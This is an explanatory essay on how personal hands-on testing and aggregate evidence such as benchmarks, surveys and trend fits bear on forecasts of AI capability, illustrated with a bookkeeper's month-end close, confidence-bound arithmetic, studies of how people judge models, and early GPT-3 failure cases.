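# Hands-on testing and aggregate evidence in forecasts of AI capability

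## Forecasts of AI capability and the evidence behind them

A forecast of AI capability is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Some forecasts concern a single task, such as preparing a tax return. Others concern broad milestones, such as an AI system that could replace the programmers at an AI company. Businesses use these forecasts to plan hiring, and governments use them to decide how soon a new danger will require legislation.

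Forecasters use two kinds of evidence. The first is direct experience with a model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude), which a person gets by giving it work and examining the results. The second is pooled evidence, which includes surveys, controlled experiments, benchmark scores and the trends fitted to those scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run in the same way on many models. The two kinds of evidence often support different conclusions, partly because they bear on different parts of the forecaster's question.

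### Level, rate and threshold

A forecast of when AI will reach some milestone needs three quantities, whether or not the forecaster writes them down. The level is how good the systems are now. The rate is how fast they are improving. The threshold is the level at which some consequence follows, for example that a firm stops hiring for a job. If the thing measured doubles at a steady pace, the arithmetic fits on one line:

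time remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ level)

In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a forecast of when AI would reach the level of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group tracked uplift, which here means the factor by which AI assistance multiplies programmers' speed. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that doubles is the excess over 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was then 2, that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20, and that the excess would double every five months. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

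The result is more sensitive to the starting value for present uplift than to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the group's fuller model, adds less than four months. But Kokotajlo also gave 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, and starting there more than doubles the wait, to about 44 months. The calculation needs a starting value, but a 4% speedup is hard to distinguish from none.

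An earlier forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), was uncertain mainly about the threshold for a superhuman programmer. It measured progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated rate of success. It took the starting time horizon to be 15 minutes and gave the doubling time a range of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland's range for the time horizon a superhuman programmer would need ran from one month to 1,200 years. At the forecast's central doubling time of 4.5 months, the ends of that range are about 14 doublings apart, or roughly five years of progress. More careful testing of 2025 models would have done little to narrow the range, because the doubt was about what programming work demands. The AI Futures Project later said it preferred uplift partly because nobody could say which time horizon matched the milestone, or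 whether any finite one did.

### An everyday case: the month-end close

Suppose a forecaster is asked when an AI system will do a bookkeeper's month-end close unaided. To do the close, a bookkeeper checks the firm's ledger against bank statements and other records, posts missing transactions, records costs the firm has incurred but not yet paid, and explains why the figures differ from the budget.

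A bookkeeper who gives an AI system one month's books learns a good deal about the threshold, or how good the work must be to be acceptable. She knows how large an error the owner would overlook, which mistakes cause problems later, and who is responsible for them. She learns less about the current level of AI capability, because she sees only how one model did on one firm's books in one month. She learns nothing about the rate of improvement unless she gave the same books to last year's model and kept the results.

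A benchmark has roughly the opposite strengths. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 160 closing tasks at ten invented companies. In July 2026 the best of nine models met 56.4% of the grading criteria, which is far better evidence about the level of capability than one firm's books can give. By November, the benchmark's public page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, showed a top score of 71.5%. Measuring a rate of progress requires the same test at both dates, but the set had shrunk to 100 tasks, so some of the 15-point gain may come from the change of tasks.

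The word "unaided" causes more difficulty. Benchek and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task. The best any model managed was to get 21.5% of tasks entirely right at least once in the eight runs, and no model got more than 2.6% right all eight times. An owner who checks every figure, and can tell a good attempt from a bad one, might get some use out of a system at the first of those numbers. An owner who checks nothing needs a high value of the second. Neither figure fixes how high is high enough, and that depends on the owner, the accountant and the tax office. Mercor's own judgement, even with the higher score, was that the best agents "cannot yet reliably close the books". (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools as it goes.)

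A bookkeeper who sees a model close one month of accounts well may also wrongly conclude that the threshold is close. In an earlier benchmark, AccountingBench, researchers gave models a year of a real software company's accounts to close month by month. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models of the time came within 1% of a human accountant's balances after the first month, but errors then compounded until the balances were off by more than 15%, about half a million dollars.

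A general ranking of models does not show where the threshold is either. Some groups publish a capabilities index, which gives each model one score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* (2026) lists a November trial of six models on Epoch AI's own office work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two were at the top of its index.

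### Hands-on testing and aggregate evidence

Hands-on testing is informal probing or everyday use of a model by one person, who chooses the tasks and judges the results. Aggregate evidence is evidence pooled across many tasks, people or models by a stated procedure. The procedure matters as much as the numbers because others cannot repeat one person's impression, but they can use a stated procedure to repeat the work or find faults in it.

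Hands-on testing and aggregate evidence are two ends of a range, and much of the evidence that forecasters use lies between them. In early 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI added to their work. The survey has features of both kinds of evidence, because it reports medians, but each response was one person's impression of their own work. Pooling the responses evens out differences between respondents but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

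Benchmarks also involve personal judgement, at an earlier stage. For APEX-Accounting, 42 accounting experts chose the tasks, planted contradictions in the invented companies' files, and wrote the criteria for a correct answer. When three experts separately graded the same answers, they were unanimous on 89% of the criteria and split on the rest.

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues arrange testing methods along a gradient, from multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark by the thousand to what they call open-world evaluations. In these, an agent attempts a long, messy real-world task once or a few times, and people read closely through what it did. The sample is about as small as the bookkeeper's, but an open-world evaluation leaves a public record, which her testing does not.

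### Capability, performance and elicitation

Everyday talk about what a model "can do" confuses capability with performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Performance is what happens on a given occasion. A failed attempt therefore does not prove that the capability is missing, just as playing badly on a broken piano does not prove that a pianist has forgotten how to play.

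Testers can observe only a model's performance and have to infer its capability from that. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) offers a useful check on whether a number describes the model or only the test. Adding fifty easy questions to an exam raises every score without making any model better, but a true measure of capability should not change.

For forecasting, a more practical definition of capability is what a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, budget and number of attempts. A capability claim that omits these conditions is indefinite, and Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that it is really a claim about one test set-up. They also show how small losses might compound. If nine features of a set-up each reduce measured performance by an independent 10%, the tester sees only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what the model can do. They note that real losses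 are not independent, since a good tool can make up for a poor prompt. Still, a tester who gets each detail slightly wrong can greatly underestimate the model.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: writing prompts that break the task into parts, giving the model a command line or internet access, generating several answers and picking the best, or placing the model inside a program that has it revise its work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also calls elicitation part science and part craft. Benchek and colleagues found, surprisingly, that all three models they tested did slightly better with a limit on the amount of text they could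 process than without one, apparently because seeing the limit led them to settle on an answer.

The best that a model can do is usually better than what an ordinary user gets from it. Which of the two matters to a forecaster depends on the question. A forecast of computer crime should consider the model's best performance, because a skilled attacker will work hard to get the most out of it, while a forecast of office employment next year should probably consider typical performance. Kapoor and colleagues stress that the best performance can also give early warning, because what is possible today only with expert help and a large budget may soon be widespread.

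### Random error, bias and selection effects

Random error, one of the two basic ways evidence can be wrong, is scatter that comes from luck, such as which tasks the tester picked or whether the model took a wrong turn on a particular run. It shrinks as the number of cases grows. If a model truly succeeds half the time and the tasks are independent, the typical error in its measured success rate over n tasks is √(0.25 ÷ n), which is 25 percentage points for four tasks and 5 for a hundred.

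Bias is error in a consistent direction, and adding more cases does not reduce it. If the invented companies in an accounting benchmark keep tidier files than real firms do, a thousand more tasks from those companies would measure performance on tidy files more precisely without bringing the estimate any closer to performance at real firms. Large samples can therefore mislead, because their narrow margin of error accounts only for chance.

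Selection effects are a common source of bias, arising when the cases observed are not typical of the cases that matter. They affect hands-on testers who try a model only on problems they have already failed to solve themselves, or who hear about spectacular successes and funny failures but never ordinary results. They affect benchmarks because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, designers need tasks that they can specify precisely and check automatically, and companies can train their models on just that sort of task. They also affect surveys. Only about 2% of the people METR approached by email replied, and those people may well feel differently about AI from the rest.

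If people overstate how much AI helps them by the same proportion every year, their reports give the wrong level of help but the right growth rate. The AI Futures Project relied on this reasoning when it used surveys of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its forecasters thought the employees probably exaggerated, but that this would distort the trend only if the exaggeration had been growing. The exaggeration may have grown, since enthusiasm for a technology can increase as the technology improves.

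### Two starting positions

One side of the argument holds that people who do not use the models misread the numbers. About half of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in February that they never use a chatbot. Axios reported in *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) that heavy users of the newest systems have better tools, earlier access and hundreds of hours of trial and error. On this view, someone who sees a score of 56% but has never seen the failures cannot tell whether they are near misses that a colleague could fix in a minute or confident nonsense. A person who works with the models every day can also tell when a poor result comes from a bad set-up, and when a published result is out of date. The point about outdated results has some force, because Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts of papers testing language models state their conclusions about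 "AI" in general, while the typical paper tested models well behind the best available.

The other side holds that people who trust their own use generalise from a handful of cases. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on AI's effect on work that drew nearly 50 million views, and he based much of it on experience in his own job. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objected that Shumer gave no data for his claims and was wrong about reliability in particular. Reliability is hard to judge from personal experience because one person can see that a system succeeded, but needs many repeated attempts to learn how often it does. Long experience doesn't remove selection effects either, since even a thousand hours of using AI for programming provide evidence only about programming.

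Both complaints apply to an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on his software blog in April. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's voice mode would fumble very simple questions, while the best coding agent the company sold could work for an hour and restructure a whole body of code. Willison added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which many users would have had no reason to suspect. Karpathy attributed the rapid progress in coding partly to computers being able to check whether code works, which makes coding easy to train on, and partly to businesses paying well for it. The person laughing at the voice mode and the programmer amazed by the agent had both tested AI themselves and could describe accurately what they saw, but neither had much basis for forecasting how well AI would do bookkeeping.

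## What one person's test of a model can show

Suppose the bookkeeper wants to test whether a chatbot can reconcile a bank statement, which means matching each line to a ledger entry and explaining whatever is left over. She uploads the statement and ledger for March and types a request. The model matches 61 of the 64 lines correctly, and she concludes from the three errors that AI can't do reconciliations yet.

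She made six choices in reaching that conclusion, probably without noticing most of them. She picked the task, and March may have been an unusually messy month. She picked the wording, which didn't mention that the firm records its card sales in weekly batches. She used whichever version of the model the website gave her, and she made only one attempt. She judged the reply by her own standard, under which three wrong lines make a reconciliation useless. Finally, she generalised from one statement to all reconciliations and from one model to AI. If she had made any of these choices differently, she might have honestly reached the opposite conclusion.

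### How people test models

Users of AI often call this kind of informal trial "vibe-testing". Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people about it. Of those who answered, 82% had done it, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Their most common methods were to give a model tasks from their own work and to compare two models' answers side by side. When judging the answers, 92% said they considered correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% how well the answer fitted their way of working.

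The respondents were volunteers who answered posts on sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly half called themselves AI experts, most of the others had a technical background, and 92% used AI every day, so the percentages describe enthusiasts. The 86% is also easy to overinterpret, because it counts everyone who had ever had such a surprise, including someone surprised by only one of thirty models they had tried.

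The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons of models, from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They concluded that testers tailor both what they ask and how they judge the reply to themselves. To see whether this tailoring changes which model wins, they ran an experiment with simulated users. They wrote profiles of four imaginary programmers, ranging from a beginner to an advanced developer, and took 100 short problems from each of two programming benchmarks. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have asked it. Other language models then compared pairs of answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges' preferences on matters such as clarity and tone decided the winner.

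One comparison set GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. When judges applied a beginner's preferences, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of the comparisons with the problems in their original wording, but 77% with the problems rewritten as a beginner would ask them. Neutral rewording, with no personal detail added, left it at 6%, so rephrasing alone did not cause the change. The judges' standard mattered just as much as the wording. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 won 91% of the comparisons when the judges applied an advanced developer's preferences. Itzhak and colleagues read some of the answers and found a likely reason: GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while the smaller model explained itself at length, like a tutor. For some other pairs of models, the results changed much less. Between two sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese model, the beginner's preferences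 were the same with either wording.

No real beginners took part. GPT-5.1 rewrote the problems and was also one of the three judges of its own answers, although the pattern mostly held when another model did the rewriting. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original wording. Agreement was low on the few rewritten problems in the sample, and Itzhak and colleagues call that result inconclusive. The jump from 3% to 77% depends on the rewritten problems, so it may partly reflect the AI judges' biases.

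The gap between 3% and 91% is better supported, and it shows why comparisons of models can mislead people who read them for evidence of progress. Two people can read answers to the same questions accurately and still rank the models in opposite orders. A forecaster judging how capable the models are needs to know whether the tester preferred one because it got more right or because it explained more.

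### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

If the model reconciles the March statement perfectly, the bookkeeper knows it can do the task, but if it fails, she knows only that it failed with that request on that occasion. After a week of experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that sampling, meaning reading a model's outputs, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (Gwern 2020), because a tester tries only a few prompts and another might work. Gwern compared this to giving a child an IQ test. It is hard to do very well on one by accident but easy to do badly on purpose, so a low score from a child who dislikes the examiner means little.

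Professional researchers, like amateurs, have underestimated models by prompting them poorly. In the paper that introduced GPT-3, the model scored below chance on a benchmark about the meanings of words in context, but better prompts later raised its score above 70%. On translation from French to English, the model did worse with ten worked examples than with a bare request, apparently because the examples read like a story for it to continue.

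Taken literally, the argument would make it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try. In practice, failures are stronger evidence the more numerous, varied and skilful the attempts are. GPT-3 also just continued whatever text it received. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions, so small differences in wording probably matter less than they did in 2020. The bookkeeper's failure is decent evidence of what an office like hers would get from the model today, though it is a poor guide to what the model can do at its best.

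A success can mislead too. The model may have memorised the answer because the problem and its solution were in its training text. This is less likely with the bookkeeper's test than with many benchmarks, since nobody has published her ledger. The user may also supply the answer without meaning to. If the model finds an error only after she tells it to look again at line 14, she has located the error herself.

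The wording of a prompt can also make a model appear to succeed. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, examined a prompt meant to show that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense questions. The prompt told the model to reply "Yo be real" to them. Davis also gave it questions that made sense, and allowed it to answer "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many quite easy ones. Someone who tried only nonsense questions would have missed these errors and seen the model succeed repeatedly. Similarly, if a model finds an error planted in a ledger, the bookkeeper should also give it a ledger without errors, to see whether it reports one there too.

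A tester who picks the best of many outputs adds some of her own skill to the result, but she can make this a measurement by counting how many outputs it takes to find a good one. Gwern did this with poetry. With GPT-2, it took 50 to 100 poems to find one worth keeping. With its successor, GPT-3, and a well-chosen prompt, it took about five, perhaps as few as three. Both counts depend on one reader's taste, but the reader was the same, so comparing them gives some idea of how much changed between the two models.

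### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that n straight failures leave open, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

highest success rate still possible = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five failures and no successes, the upper limit on the model's success rate is 45%, so a model that does the job nearly half the time could still fail five times in a row. Twenty failures with no successes lower the limit to 14%. The same arithmetic gives a lower limit for an unbroken run of successes, as the table shows.

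| Attempts | Highest success rate still possible if all fail | Lowest success rate still possible if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

A single success proves that a model can do a task but is almost no evidence of how often it will. A bookkeeper who watches a model close five months' accounts without a mistake can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below about 55%. To be equally confident that it gets at least 95% of months right, she would need to see 59 months without a mistake, or nearly five years of books.

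The arithmetic also explains how people who test the same model can form opposite impressions. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, someone who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one success. The first person may report that the model can't do the task and the second that it can, and unless both mention the number of attempts, readers will think they disagree.

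All of this assumes that attempts are independent, and in personal tests they often aren't. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model in principle gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so twenty failures on one prompt are no more evidence than a single failure. A contributor to the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that some widely shared failures of GPT-3 were produced at this setting. A model can fail every time at temperature zero on a question it would nearly always get right if it produced several varied answers and the best-ranked one were kept.

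The bookkeeper has a milder version of this problem. If she submits the March statement twenty times with the same request, she learns how often the model reconciles that statement when asked in that way. To learn about reconciliations in general, she needs statements from different months and preferably from different firms. If she improves her request after every failure, she may well find out what the model can do, but the share of her attempts that succeed no longer estimates any well-defined success rate.

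### Guessing the next answer from the last one

Even with careful testing, the bookkeeper will try only a few tasks and will have to guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make that guess in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). In an online survey, they asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks that covered subjects such as law, literature and logic puzzles.

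In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore steered the main survey towards pairs that were likely to produce a change, so the data are better evidence of how people generalise than of how often they do. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well, from the text of the two questions, whether someone would change an estimate. This model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer but only 32% of the time after a right one. For instance, people were unlikely to revise their opinion of a model's chemistry after it answered a basic question about colour correctly, but more likely to after it got the question wrong.

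This reasoning works less well for language models than for people, who will probably get a hard question wrong if they get an easy one wrong. Llama-2, one of the models in the study, correctly worked out who was playing which position after some football players swapped places, but failed a puzzle with almost identical wording. Survey respondents who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

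Vafa and colleagues went on to ask whether people's guesses were better for some models than for others. Let b be a person's estimate of the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each guess then earned a score of

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α says how much more it matters to spot the wrong answers than the right ones. When α is 1, the score suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right. When α is 99, it suits someone who wants to be 99% sure.

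The researchers scored eight models, using predictions from their small trained model in place of live respondents, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 did best, at 0.569. With α at 99, it came last, at 0.379, behind even Alpaca, a far weaker model, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that strong models can give people false confidence, but the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at α = 99 is very small. It means roughly that the simulated person gave GPT-4 a 62% chance of being right on questions it would get wrong, and Alpaca a 61% chance on questions Alpaca would get wrong. People seem to have been about equally poor at spotting every model's mistakes, so GPT-4's much greater ability did not help here. The models are also old, and the survey showed people only one answer before they guessed again.

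Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest as an explanation that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. To test this, they used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. The version of ChatGPT they tried got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but its mistakes bore no relation to how hard people found each problem. They then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants predicting a person's results correctly expected them to be much worse on harder problems. Those predicting ChatGPT's results expected a decline about half as steep, but there was none. They also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

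Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether longer experience with a model corrects this. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. By the end, 55% of participants chose this policy when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, and 73% did when the researchers presented it as a "black box". In the first group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the second. These figures are rough, because each group had fewer than 60 people, but they are somewhat encouraging for people who learn about models by using them, since most participants worked out an unfamiliar pattern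 of strengths from feedback alone. However, a sizeable minority still had it wrong after 60 rounds, and few everyday users get such prompt and clear feedback.

The same habit can make people too pessimistic. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some mistakes made by a real parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable misreading, but advice on baby food is bizarre. Parents who saw the bizarre mistakes lowered their estimate of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than those who saw the understandable ones, and were 39% to 49% less likely to ask for a link to it afterwards.

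*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. Someone who decides that a chatbot can't be trusted with a contract because it miscounted the letters in a word is making this assumption. The conclusion may be right, but the miscount is only weak evidence for it.

### A quiz on what GPT-4 could do

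In August 2023 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, an online quiz that lets people check their intuitions about what GPT-4 can do. Players see 28 questions and state the probability that GPT-4 answered each one correctly. The quiz scores them by log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the player gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. A player who always says 50% scores 0.69.

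On Carlini's results page, the average score of other players was worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. The two exceptions were the capital of France and a calculus problem. Players also did worse at predicting whether GPT-4 would find the best move in tic-tac-toe (an average of 2.2) than in chess (1.4), although a person would find tic-tac-toe far easier.

A group can score worse than if everyone had answered 50%, even when nearly all of its members lean the right way, because log loss penalizes confident errors very heavily. Suppose nine players out of ten give the true outcome a probability of 75%, for a loss of 0.29 each, and the tenth gives it 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9. The average loss is then about 0.95, compared with 0.69 if everyone had said 50%. The quiz therefore shows that many players were much too confident, but not how often they were wrong. Carlini also warns that the questions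 concern GPT-4 as it was at its launch, and that later models probably behave very differently. The players had also chosen to take a quiz about AI, and were perhaps more confident than most people.

Newer studies have measured related intuitions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), one group predicted an AI model's choices and another predicted other people's choices. The average prediction was substantially more accurate about people than about the AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Both findings fit the idea that intuitions about AI remain unreliable. But neither study asked people to predict which questions a current model would get right, so they don't show whether people have become better at that since 2023.

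### Old versions and changed settings

Many people form their view of AI from a product that is well behind the best available. In December 2023 Willison (2023) quoted a speaker who regularly asked audiences for a show of hands on which models they had used. Nearly everyone had used the free version of ChatGPT, and almost no one had used GPT-4, then the better, paid model. Karpathy's example of the voice mode and the coding agent showed that the gap remained in 2026. In February of that year Willison (2026) quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who put the share of ChatGPT users who do not pay at 90% or more. Evans also thought that OpenAI wanted advertising revenue partly so it could give those users its most powerful models. If that happens, free users' impressions will become a better guide to what AI can do.

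This error distorts estimates of how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2024 and a paid coding agent in 2026 may attribute the whole difference to two years of progress, when part of it comes from the change of product. Someone who has used the same old model throughout will see no progress.

Recording the model's name helps, but it doesn't fully identify what was tested. During March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. The company eventually traced the complaints to three changes, which the trade publication LeadDev summarised. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering from "high" to "medium". On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning partway through a session. On 16 April, it added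 an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses. This made the model's code worse, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later. As Willison noted, the faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. A programmer who tested Claude Code in February and again in late March would have seen the same model name both times, and could reasonably have concluded that the model was declining.

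### Judging the answer

A person testing a model can easily mistake a pleasant answer for a correct one. The writer Thane Ruthenis, quoted in Willison (2025), suggested that companies could easily win over informal testers by giving a model a better personality. Ruthenis had been misled by OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources. Its summaries seemed dense and intelligent at first, but the content of most of them turned out to be poor, and the good impression disappeared once Ruthenis had learned to recognise this. This is one person's account, but the problem it describes grows as models write better, because bad reasoning becomes harder to notice on a quick reading.

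The bookkeeper has some protection against this, because she can check whether a reconciliation balances. She has much less when she asks the model to explain why the firm's costs were above budget. A fluent explanation may be wrong, and she can find out only by doing the analysis herself.

Judging a model becomes harder still once it is better at the task than the person testing it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, illustrates this with chess. A weak player would lose both to a chess program from the early 1980s and to a modern one. Without ratings, the player would be impressed as programs went from hopeless to unbeatable for him, and would then think progress had stopped, even though the programs kept getting much stronger. Goedecke argues that steadily improving language models would likewise seem to progress rapidly up to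 the user's own level and then plateau.

If that is right, a report that new models no longer feel any better is weak evidence of a slowdown, at least when it comes from someone the models have overtaken at the tasks they are testing. It isn't evidence of continued progress either, since a real plateau would feel the same. However, a user who can't judge a model's reasoning can often still judge the result, such as whether a program that used to crash now runs.

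### Shared examples and famous prompts

Most people see far more of other people's tests than they run themselves, and people choose which tests to share. In the thread about GPT-3, the same contributor observed that people like to share good samples, but critics like to share bad ones even more. The contributor complained that magazines and other blogs kept citing one blog post of GPT-3's failures as proof that the model was stupid, even though the post's conclusions were wrong.

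Examples shared on social media reveal little about how often a model succeeds. Suppose a thousand people each try a task once and the model succeeds 99% of the time. About ten of them will see a failure, and if only those ten post screenshots, readers will see ten failures and no successes. If the model instead succeeds 1% of the time and only the successful users post, readers will see about ten successes from a model that nearly always fails. Readers can't work out the success rate because nobody on social media knows how many people tried. A shared success does show that the model can do the task, provided the answer wasn't memorised or supplied. Shared failures are more useful for learning what kinds of mistake a model makes than how often it makes them.

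Some tests become famous, and that reduces their value. Chatbots used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but people have repeated the question so widely that a tester now learns very little from a correct answer, because the model may have memorized it instead of learning to count letters. Other tests become harder to judge as models improve. Goedecke gives the example of Willison's well-known test, which asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Early on, anyone could see which pelican was better. But when one model puts the bird's feet correctly on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which drawing is better, let alone which model.

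AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train for public benchmarks, as Goedecke points out, and they could also train for a personal prompt if enough people repeat it. The tester can't tell from the answer whether this has happened, but can partly address the problem by changing the details, for example by asking about a different word or a different animal on a different vehicle. If a model draws the pelican very well but a giraffe on a tractor very badly, it was probably trained for the pelican prompt.

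### What everyday use finds that scores miss

Despite these weaknesses, personal use reveals some things that benchmark scores don't. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, people most often said that benchmarks failed to capture how well a model fitted their way of working and preferred style. They also mentioned how it handled vague requests, whether it behaved consistently, and whether they could trust it. Several of these qualities affect how useful a model will be in an office. A typical benchmark question is complete and clearly worded, but the owner of a small firm is more likely to hand over a folder of receipts and ask the bookkeeper to "sort out the travel stuff". Whether a model responds to such a request by asking the right question or by making a silent assumption may determine whether people can rely on it.

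Everyday use can also correct a first impression, given time. Goedecke recalls that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the general view was that it wasn't a strong model. Three months later he had come to prefer a version of it for programming because, in his experience, it solved more of the hard problems. He tested models by giving them tasks he was also working on himself, so he lost little when a model failed and was in a position to judge its answer. But this method is slow, and a programmer can use it on only a few models at a time. By the time he has formed a firm opinion of one model, its successor may already be out, so a forecaster who relies on such opinions will tend to be some months out of date.

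The complaints about Claude Code are a stronger case, because users noticed a real fault before the company's own tests detected it. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March. It said they were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither staff use nor automated tests initially reproduced the problems. This was partly because each change affected different users at different times, so the decline looked patchy overall. Thousands of people doing ordinary work covered far more combinations of settings, session lengths and types of code than a fixed set of tests could.

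But users also report declines that have not taken place. When Anthropic admitted to a separate fault in August 2025, which had degraded some of Claude's answers for 56.5 hours, Willison thought it notable because such complaints are often unfounded. A user who has a run of bad luck or moves on to harder tasks will see more failures even if the model hasn't changed. Reports of the same decline from many users in the same week are stronger evidence than one user's report, but less so if those users had all been reading each other's complaints.

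## Forecasts based on personal tests and how they turned out

People who publish their own tests of AI often claim both that a model can't do a task and that AI won't be able to do it for years. In the best-known cases, the first claim was usually right, but the second was often wrong. For example, a bookkeeper whose chatbot botches a bank reconciliation has evidence that this model can't handle that request, but almost no basis for saying that AI won't do reconciliations for years.

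Nobody can compute a success rate from those cases, because they are famous for being bold, funny or badly mistaken, and no one has a list of the forecasts that testers made quietly. Deadlines also skew the record, because someone who bets that AI won't do something by 2029 can lose next month but can't win until 2029, so sceptics lose most of the bets that end early.

### Failures that later models corrected

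In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a set of GPT-3's mistakes in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague who had it ran their prompts. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a host has to get a table through a narrow doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. It also had a lawyer go to court in a bathing suit.

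Marcus and Davis expected defenders to reply that better wording would fix these errors. They showed that GPT-3 did call the juice safe when the prompt offered a choice between "safe" and "dangerous", but objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That was a fair complaint about GPT-3 as a product in 2020. But they also argued that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit" since GPT-2, and that more data would produce more fluent text but not trustworthy intelligence.

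Their test could not have measured how much had changed since GPT-2. They designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it answered sensibly. A model will do badly on questions chosen this way no matter how much it has improved.

The blogger Scott Alexander drew the opposite conclusion from the same failures. In June 2022 he gave six of the prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it at 4.5 out of 6 (Alexander, 2022, *My Bet*). He also tried nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2 in January 2020, and the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. In March 2023 a forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 correctly.

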